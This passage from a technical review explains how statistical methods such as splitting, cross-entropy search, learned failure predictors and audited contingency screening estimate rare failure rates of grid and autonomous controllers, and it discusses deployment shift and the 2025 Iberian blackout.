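| Splitting | $4.89\times10^{-4}$ | 33% | 489 |
| Plain sampling | $4.43\times10^{-4}$ | 69% | 1.6 |

Plain sampling produced no unstable cases in 22 of its 100 tests, so those estimates were zero. The lowest estimate from splitting was $1.75\times10^{-4}$, a little over a third of the value from a separate benchmark of 100,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 19,000 runs to match splitting's 33% variation, about five times as many as splitting needs. The difference grows as the event becomes rarer. Most of the unstable cases involved unusually low demand at one particular bus, which also showed what to fix.

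When a controller acts over many steps, testers can split a run in progress. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes saving the simulator's complete state whenever a run crosses a threshold, then starting several runs from that state with new random events.

How well splitting works depends on the score. In the example with two failure regions, splitting on $x$ moves the samples toward 4 and again gives half the true probability, while splitting on the absolute value of $x$ finds both regions. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a harder case, in which the failure depends on unlikely timing. A score that ignores timing doesn't show when a run is getting closer to such a failure, so the paper's score includes the state of the system's timers.

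### Adaptive search

The cross-entropy method also uses a score, but uses it to improve the sampler $q$. It draws scenarios from the current $q$, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and fits a new $q$ to them, with weights $p/q$ to correct for drawing from $q$ instead of $p$. In the normal example with a single failure region, the center of $q$ moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2. The method then estimates the failure probability from a final batch of runs drawn from the last $q$.

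*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a 240-bus model of the western North American grid. The paper studies a common, usually harmless fault in which one of a line's three phases short-circuits and protection equipment briefly disconnects that phase. Occasionally, the disturbance overloads a distant line or transformer, and the overload persists after the faulted line is back in service.

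A detailed simulator takes about half a minute to compute each second of grid time. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 100,000 runs, which would last nearly a year if each covered ten seconds. Almada and colleagues therefore fitted a much simpler model to the detailed simulator and used it for the search. The search varies which of 329 lines has the fault and how long the phase stays disconnected. For each fault, it estimates the probability that each monitored line or transformer will be overloaded for longer than a set time. Neither this study nor the nine-bus study involves a learned controller, but testers could apply the same methods to a learned controller by adding it to the simulated grid.

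Reinforcement learning can also search for failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn a test into a task for an adversary whose actions are the random disturbances. For a self-driving car, the adversary might control a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and receive a reward for a collision. One established version, adaptive stress testing, also rewards the adversary for choosing likely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable failure. It tends to settle on one kind of failure, which is enough to show that the system can fail but not to estimate how often.

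Researchers have used such adversaries on power grids mainly for training. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), an opponent receives the same observations as the controller and chooses at each step whether to disconnect a line. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that a controller trained against a learned opponent had no blackouts in 10 evaluation episodes, while every other controller had at least one. With only 10 episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its blackout rate is 26% per episode.

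The tester can convert a failure rate measured under attack into one for normal operation by weighting each blackout by $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the outages that led to it in normal operation and $q$ is their probability under attack. This works only if the adversary chooses outages at random with known probabilities and gives every outage that could cause a blackout a nonzero probability.

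### Learning where to look from weaker controllers

Splitting and the cross-entropy method work poorly if the only signal is whether a run failed, because there is nothing to rank when almost every run succeeds. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a workaround that has influenced much of the later work on learned controllers. They used failures from early in training, when a controller fails far more often, to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. This took no extra simulation because the runs came from training.

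To find one failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the fully trained controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing conditions from the usual distribution $p$ and keeping each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure. If the predictions were perfect, this would be the best possible sampler for cases where the same starting conditions only sometimes lead to failure.

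The method was tested on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
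| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor reduces the number of episodes much less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because the sampler has to cover all the common failures, not just the easiest one to trigger. The reduction in time is also smaller than the reduction in episodes. Finding a humanoid failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

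The method was also better than random testing for choosing between controllers. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers quickly found the weak ones and chose a controller that was more than three times as reliable.

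The approach relies on weak and strong controllers failing in similar situations. The predictor has to identify the most dangerous situations, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the final controller fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones, which could easily happen on a grid. An early version might overload lines on hot evenings. The final version might handle those evenings but have learned to save money by running with little reserve, so that it fails when a generator trips on a mild night. The predictor would still direct the search to hot evenings rather than mild nights.

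Even in these experiments, weak and strong controllers didn't fail in exactly the same situations. When the researchers reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, one of the humanoid controllers handled all of them, although it still failed from others. The predictor worked because it had learned what the conditions that caused failures in training had in common.

If the predictor underestimates the risk of some failures, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain tests in parallel and relying on those if they find several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This protects against common failures that the predictor overlooks, but not rare ones. They could confirm the estimates in their own experiments because they had measured the true rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid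 episodes. Testers who need the method because they can't run that many episodes don't have this check.

### Guarding against a missed region

Arief and colleagues aimed for an estimate of the failure probability that could be too high but not too low. Their method assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a failure, in the same direction, also causes a failure. A safe run then shows that all milder disturbances are also safe. The method treats everything outside this proven-safe region as a possible failure, using a neural network to draw a smooth, conservative boundary. It then finds the most likely point in each part of the possible-failure region and centers part of the sampler on each one. This search encodes ReLU units with binary variables, as verifiers of optimal power flow networks do.

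In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the method's upper bounds were always valid. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of two important failure points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but in a real test nobody would know in advance that two was the right number.

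The researchers also simulated a car following another vehicle whose driver brakes and accelerates at random. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with plain sampling. Plain sampling found no crashes, so the true rate is unknown.

The monotone assumption is plausible here because the following car uses a fixed formula and harder braking ahead is more dangerous. Plots of the crash region for a few of the 15 disturbances also supported it. The assumption is less plausible for a learned grid controller. A neural network might fail to react when load is 10% above the forecast but switch a line and prevent the overload at 15%. A safe run at 15% would then wrongly rule out the failure at 10%, and the upper bound would no longer be guaranteed.

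Moss and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts failures and estimates its own uncertainty. They use it to choose three scenarios to simulate in each round: one where its uncertainty is highest, one near the predicted boundary between safety and failure, and one where it predicts a failure. They tested these choices separately and together on an artificial problem with two failure regions, using 90 runs each time.

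| How the method chose scenarios | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | 4% | 4.4% |
| Predicted boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failure | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Testing the scenarios predicted to fail found by far the most failures but gave a poor estimate of how often failures happen. Testing scenarios with uncertain outcomes gave nearly the best estimate because it covered both regions, though it found few failures.

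They then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network failed in 571 of the 999 approaches simulated with this method, and its estimated failure probability in operation was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs, enough for an estimate with an error of around 40%. The method is being used to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo plane with the US aviation regulator.

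The runway test varied only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. With two inputs, 999 runs can cover the whole range fairly densely, but a grid may have a hundred loads, and no practical number of runs could cover all their combinations. The final estimate comes from the statistical model's predictions and not directly from the 999 runs, so any errors in those predictions affect it. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) trains a statistical model and an importance sampler together on the same simulations, so more of a limited number of runs is available for each.

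Importance sampling is also harder for controllers that act over time, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step, and small differences build up. If $p/q$ is 1.1 at each of 200 steps, the weight of the run is nearly 200 million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this with a neural network that chooses the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state of the system. The network can leave the system alone most of the time and disturb it only when a disturbance is likely to matter.

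They compared it with plain sampling, the cross-entropy method and the reinforcement-learning method of Corso, Kim and colleagues. The four test systems had failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, and each test used 50,000 runs. The table shows the average size of the error over ten tests.

| System | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
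| Balancing a pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding each other | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

In the pendulum test, the cross-entropy sampler missed a failure region. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the sampler only ever pushed it one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about five percentage points, so repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. The state-dependent sampler pushed the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning and found both kinds of fall. Its error was 6%, about the smallest this comparison could show, because the reference value has an error of around 7% itself, having come from 10 million plain runs with about 200 failures.

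### The assumed distribution and the simulator

All these methods estimate the probability of failure in a particular simulator under an assumed distribution of scenarios. For rare events, the estimate is very sensitive to that distribution. In the normal example with one failure region, if the true standard deviation of the load were 10% larger than assumed, the controller would fail more than four times as often. If the load instead followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the assumed standard deviation, extreme deviations would be more common and failures would be 56 times as common as under the normal distribution. Reducing the sampling error from 10% to 5% matters little when errors this large are possible. A tester can measure the standard deviation well from ordinary days, but estimating how common extreme deviations are requires data from extreme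 days, and few of those are on record.

Moss and colleagues likewise say that the runway detector's estimated failure probability depends largely on the assumed distribution. They assumed that the approach angle averages 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and they suggest learning the distribution from recorded flights.

A targeted search also depends more on the simulator's accuracy than ordinary testing does, because it seeks out extreme conditions, where engineers have had the fewest chances to compare the simulator with reality. Some of the failures it finds may exist only in the simulator. The search also can't find failures that the simulator doesn't represent, such as a generator disconnecting because of a protection setting that nobody included. Almada and colleagues compute their probabilities from a simple model of a detailed simulator, so their results also depend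 on how well the two match. They compared the simple model's angles and frequencies with the detailed simulator's, using faults on lines they had left out when fitting the simple model.

Moss and colleagues propose checking the runway simulator by flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the results. Grid operators can run fewer such experiments because they would not overload real lines to test a simulator. They can compare the simulator's output with recordings of past disturbances, but few of those will be as extreme as the scenarios that a search finds.

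## When deployment differs from the test

A controller can pass a well-designed test and still fail in use because it meets conditions the testers did not simulate. This difference between test and use is called deployment shift, and it has three main sources.

Grid conditions can change after a test, for example when new data centers raise demand at night or a solar farm reverses the usual flow on a line. Testers can reweight their old results if only the frequency of each kind of day has changed, but they need new scenarios if new kinds of day have appeared.

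The simulator can also be wrong from the start. If it has an incorrect line rating, for example, running more scenarios doesn't help, because every one of them contains the same error.

Finally, the controller can cause the shift itself. Suppose human operators always kept a certain line below 80% of its rating, and their records show that single outages rarely overloaded its neighbors. A learned controller then takes over and saves money by running the line at 95%. Demand, weather and equipment are the same as before, but the old records no longer describe how the grid operates. Simulating the new controller avoids this problem when estimating its own violation rate, because the simulation visits the states that the controller's actions lead to. The problem remains for anything that developers calibrated on the operators' records, such as the threshold of a safety critic.

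### Exchangeability

Calibration means using past cases to choose a threshold or a safety margin. It works if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Suppose an operator has recorded the peak loading of a line on 19 days. If the next day is exchangeable with those, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds all the others is 1 in 20, so the highest past value is a 95% limit for the new day. In general, a new value is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of $n$ past values with probability at least

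$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

Conformal prediction uses this result to put limits on a model's errors. It is attractive for neural networks because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, but it does require exchangeability. If a new controller starts running on the twentieth day, that day's peak is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Recording 1,900 days under the old controller would only make the old controller's limit more precise.

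The 95% is also an average over all kinds of days. If outages happen on 4% of days, the controller could violate the limit on every one of them and still meet the 95% requirement overall.

### A linear screen under stress

To check the N-1 criterion exactly, an operator has to run a full power-flow calculation for every possible outage. Operators often save time with a linear screen, which estimates the flow on line $l$ after the loss of line $k$ as

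$$\hat{f}_l = f_l + D_{lk} f_k$$

where $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the outage and $D_{lk}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $l$. If line $k$ carries 80 MW, line $l$ carries 60 MW and the share is 0.4, the screen predicts 92 MW on line $l$. The operator then runs the full calculation only for outages that look dangerous. The screen is a physics approximation, with no training data and no neural network.

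Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, tested such a screen under changed conditions. Each outage was scored based on the worst overload that the screen predicted. Using past operating points, Manoharan set the highest threshold at which no more than 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line, then raised the loads to stress the grid further. On a 300-bus grid, the threshold still met this limit. On a 118-bus grid and on PEGASE, a 1,354-bus model based on the European grid, the share of skipped outages that would overload a line reached 50% to 86%.

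Manoharan tried continually adjusting the threshold as results came in, but on PEGASE the rate still could not fall below about 50%. Under stress, 97% of the outages that violated a limit had scores indicating no overload. Suppose that 100 outages are dangerous and 100 are safe, and that 97 of the dangerous ones share the lowest score with all the safe ones. The strictest threshold that skips anything will skip all 197, and 49% of those are dangerous. A looser threshold would only add the other three dangerous outages, so the operator's only safe option is to skip none.

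The tests were severe, with 63% of single outages on the 118-bus grid and 34% on PEGASE causing an overload across all operating points. No operator would knowingly run a grid in that condition. The results are good evidence that a screen can fail without warning, but they don't show how often this would happen on a real grid.

### Auditing a random sample

Manoharan's solution is to stop relying on past data. For each new operating point, the method works as follows:

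1. Score every single-line outage with the linear screen.
2. Draw a random sample of the outages without regard to whether they look dangerous, and run the full power-flow calculation on each one.
3. Take the possible thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each, count the audited outages it would skip and the violations among them, and calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the violation rate.
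4. Continue to looser thresholds as long as this limit stays within the budget, and stop at the first one that fails.
5. Run the full calculation on every outage that scores above the last accepted threshold, and skip the remaining ones.

If no threshold passes, the operator checks every outage. Testing stops at the first failure because trying every threshold and keeping the most convenient one would bias the result, as choosing the best of several controllers on a test set does.

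This guarantee holds even if the present doesn't resemble the past, because the sample comes from the operating point in question and the only randomness is in which outages it includes. It also holds even with a poor screen. If dangerous outages have low scores, some will turn up in the sample, the thresholds will fail, and the operator will have to run more full calculations.

Finding no violations in a small sample of the outages below the threshold is weak evidence that the others have none. The table shows how many of these outages the operator has to audit without finding a violation before skipping the rest.

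| Budget (highest allowed violation rate) | Audits needed for 90% confidence | Audits needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 19 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

One violation in the sample would raise the minimum sample size from 19 to 30. Manoharan used 90% confidence and a violation budget of 15% for the main results, which gives a minimum of 15. However, the method chose each sample size from eight candidates after the audit results were available, and correcting for this raised the minimum to 27.

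The savings depend on the grid and the budget. This table gives the share of outages that still needed a full calculation.

| Grid | Outages per operating point | 15% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 173 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300-bus | about 268 | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| PEGASE | about 1,749 | 47% | 53% | 76% |

With a 15% budget, the method therefore avoided between 29% and 75% of the calculations. Among the outages it skipped, about 1% or fewer violated a limit. (A separate table in the paper gives 23% for PEGASE instead of 47%. That can't be right if 34% of the outages there were dangerous, because at least 14% of the skipped ones would then have violated a limit, and the same table reports 0.3%.)

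The saving on PEGASE is surprising because the linear screen did so badly there. On its own, the screen flagged only about 1% of outages, and 34% of those it skipped were dangerous, the same proportion as among all outages. Lowering the cutoff by 10% as a safety margin made no difference. The saving probably arose because most operating points on that grid were either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe, so a random sample was enough to tell which.

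The time saved can be small in absolute terms. Checking every outage on the 300-bus grid took about three seconds, and the audit reduced this to 0.8 seconds. An operator making one decision every five minutes would have ample time for the full check. The audit is more useful on a much larger grid, or for a controller that compares hundreds of possible actions before choosing one.

### What the audit leaves open

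The budget limits the rate of violations, whereas the N-1 criterion allows none. If an operator skips 1,000 outages with a 1% budget, ten of them could still overload a line. The guarantee also doesn't limit how severe any single violation could be. Manoharan recommends always checking the few outages that would do the most damage.

The budget applies to all the outages below the threshold, including the audited ones, which the operator already knows about. The rate among the unaudited ones could be slightly higher. If a fifth of the outages below the threshold are audited, a 15% budget allows a rate of up to about 19% among the rest. The 95% confidence applies to one operating point at a time, so with a decision every five minutes it would allow about 14 wrong certificates a day. Manoharan found far fewer in practice, with none at single operating points in hundreds of thousands of trials.

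The guarantee covers only thermal limits under the single-line outages on the list. It does not cover voltage limits or outages that split the grid, which made up about 5% of the total on the 300-bus grid.

Manoharan did not test a trained learning-based controller. The closest experiment, on the 300-bus grid, replaced a simple rule for sharing demand among generators with a program that minimizes generation cost while ignoring outages. With the same loads, the share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. A threshold calibrated under the old rule gave a violation rate of 16.6%, just over the 15% budget. With the audit, the rate was 4.3%, but 84% of outages needed the full calculation. This is direct evidence that changing the controller can invalidate a calibration, though the effect was much smaller than when Manoharan raised the loads. A learned controller might cause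 a larger or smaller shift.

### Certificates after an unfamiliar outage

An audit is too slow for frequency control, where a controller has to act within a fraction of a second of a fault. Taghieh and Park (2026), in *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control*, used conformal calibration for this problem on a simulated nine-bus grid with three generators. Their controller predicts frequencies from recorded data and chooses its action by solving an optimization problem. A neural network estimates how wrong the prediction might be, and the controller uses this estimate as a safety margin. It tries to keep the predicted frequency at least that far inside the allowed band, which extends 0.5 hertz either side of nominal. It issues a certificate for the next time step only if the margin is narrower than the band and an available action meets the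 tightened limit.

To calibrate the margin, they ran 41 scenarios and recorded the largest ratio of actual to estimated error in each. They then multiplied all the network's estimates by the 40th smallest of these ratios. By the formula above, the scaled estimates should be at least as large as the actual error throughout a new scenario with a probability of at least 40/42, or about 95%. They used one ratio per scenario because time steps in the same run are not independent, and because the controller itself decides when to certify.

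The margin held throughout 38 of 42 test scenarios, or 90%. Chance alone would produce a result at least this poor about one time in five. The tests also involve mild controller-induced shift, because Taghieh and Park calibrated with the margin switched off, and switching it on changes what the controller does. In the four scenarios where the margin failed, it failed only at time steps the controller had not certified, so no certificate was wrong in these tests. The controller certified 47% of time steps with the neural network's margin and none with a fixed margin.

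The researchers excluded one line from all the training, calibration and test scenarios, then simulated a nearby short circuit that permanently disconnected it. An ordinary version of the controller, without the corrected prediction or the margin, lost control of the frequency completely. With the new controller, the frequency left the allowed band for about a tenth of a second, by at most 0.06 hertz, and settled 0.31 hertz below nominal. During the fault and the half second after it, the margin widened to about 2.4 hertz, nearly five times the allowed deviation, so the controller issued no certificates. It certified every step from five seconds onward and 87% of the run overall, and every certificate was correct.

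This result is encouraging, especially because the controller withheld certification when its predictions were worst. But it is a single run, and conformal theory does not guarantee it because the scenario was not exchangeable with the calibration set. When Taghieh and Park repeated the test on the other five switchable lines, the controller issued four wrong certificates in a row after one of the lines disconnected. The estimated margin was about 0.1 hertz, while the actual error ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 hertz.

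This line had disconnected in the training scenarios, but only without a fault or with a fault and a quick reconnection, never permanently after a fault. The controller coped with the loss of a line that never disconnected in training, but failed on this familiar line when the sequence of events was new. Checking which components appear in the training data would not have predicted this.

### The Iberian blackout

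An audit or calibration set cannot include an event that nobody has listed or simulated. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how a grid can fail through such an event. People were running the grid with conventional tools, so the blackout is evidence about contingency lists and grid models, not about how learned controllers perform.

Checks before the blackout had found little wrong. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade-press summary of the official factual report, says planners had detected no violations of the N-1 criterion. According to Gouverneur (2025), *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, slides on the same report, solar and wind output were typical for a spring day. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, but the Spanish operator assessed the grid's security that morning and decided that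 no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

The failure involved reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any, which raised the voltage at other plants and could make them disconnect too.

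Operators had unintentionally moved the grid closer to this danger. Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to oscillate, and they responded by connecting more lines and reducing exports. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. The final sequence was very fast:

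| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining AC lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

A standard test would have missed this for several reasons. The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was only 418 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. The protection responded to the voltage on the other side, which a transmission grid simulator may not calculate. Synchronism was lost only 22 seconds after the trip, so a simulation in five-minute or half-hour steps could not have shown the sequence.

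The planning model also overestimated how well generators would control voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, says it always assumed in its daily calculations that generators would meet their voltage-control obligations. ENTSO-E's investigators found that some conventional generators had not met the requirements, and that the rules did not specify how fast they had to respond.

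In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator Red Eléctrica counts the failures individually and reaches N-12. No contingency list could cover every combination of 12 failures, since a grid with 186 lines has about $2.5\times10^{18}$ ways to lose 12 of them. But the count makes the blackout look less predictable than it was, because many of the failures were consequences of earlier ones. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in showing that the event went far beyond what it was required to plan for.

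Albustami and Taha (2025) argue in *The Iberian Blackout* that the exact sequence of events would have been hard to predict, but that the underlying weaknesses were visible in advance, including the narrow gap between normal voltages and those at which plants disconnect. There had also been near misses. Red Eléctrica reports that railway transformers in Zaragoza tripped about an hour and a half before the blackout, while transmission voltages were within limits, and calls this a possible prelude. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, reports that overvoltage had often disconnected equipment in Spain before.

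Albustami and Taha built a screening tool that includes the plants' protection relays and estimates whether one event will set off further trips within about a second. Of 185 events on four test grids, the tool flagged all 55 that were dangerous and five that were not. On a 2,000-bus grid set up to resemble Spain's, a fall in renewable output was enough to start a cascade like the one that occurred there, and the tool flagged it beforehand. It also flagged 45 of the other 73 events, so an operator would have had many warnings to consider.

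This suggests that a better model could have made the blackout foreseeable without a list of 12-part failures. However, the researchers knew what had happened when they designed the tool, and they tested it against simulations of the same models it uses. The tool also considers only the starting events that someone has chosen, as an ordinary contingency list does. It needs data that operators may not have. When Albustami and Taha gave it only transmission-side measurements, it had too little information about 98% of the plants and could not certify any event as safe.

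### Whether a shield can replace testing

If test scenarios can't cover everything, one could argue that testing matters less than a good runtime shield. A shield works from the grid's actual state, however rare that state is and whether or not testers foresaw it. It also keeps working when developers replace the controller. The argument is persuasive where the shield's model is accurate and a safe alternative exists, because the shield can then catch a bad action that no test revealed.

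But a shield can block only the dangers that its model includes. On the day of the blackout, a shield that checked line loadings and transmission voltages would probably have found nothing wrong just before the Granada trip. A shield's information can also be out of date. EPRI notes that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and that tools that rerun every five or ten minutes can fall behind when switching is rapid.

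A cautious error margin doesn't solve this if it is based on data from normal conditions. Taghieh and Park also calculated a worst-case bound on their prediction error, using errors measured on the intact grid. For one-step-ahead predictions, the bound held throughout only 15 of the 42 test scenarios, and during faults the actual error was up to three times the bound.

Sometimes there is also no safe action. Albustami and Taha took the 60 events on their test grids that they predicted would push a plant's voltage to its relay setting, and looked for a fast adjustment of reactive power that would prevent further trips. They found one for 34. In most of the other cases, the voltage jumped past the relay setting at the moment of the event, before any equipment could respond. A shield would have had to act earlier, by keeping the grid out of states where such an event was dangerous. Six of the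 34 still cascaded after the one-second window that the calculation covered. Extending the window to two seconds prevented those cascades but required 1.3 to 2 times as much reactive power.

Spanish operators were in a similar position before the blackout. They had decided to start another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. Once the cascade began, a safety system automatically shed load to restore the frequency. Red Eléctrica explains that this raised the voltage further.

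Adding a safety margin can also backfire, though less severely. In Taghieh and Park's test scenarios, the controller had 313 violations without the margin and 356 with it, counting each generator at each time step. During faults, no available action could satisfy the tightened limits, so the controller relaxed them in a way that also loosened the limits on generators that still needed them. The controller was also too slow for real use, taking about a second to choose each action when it needed one every 19 milliseconds.

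If a shield can reliably recognize and replace actions that would cause an overload, developers have less need to know how often the controller alone proposes them. But they then have to test the shield, including how often it finds no safe alternative in the states the controller reaches. They should run this test in a more detailed simulator than the one inside the shield, and with deliberate errors in the shield's data. If both simulators use a line rating that is 10% too high, the test could show no violations while the real line runs at up to 110% of its limit.
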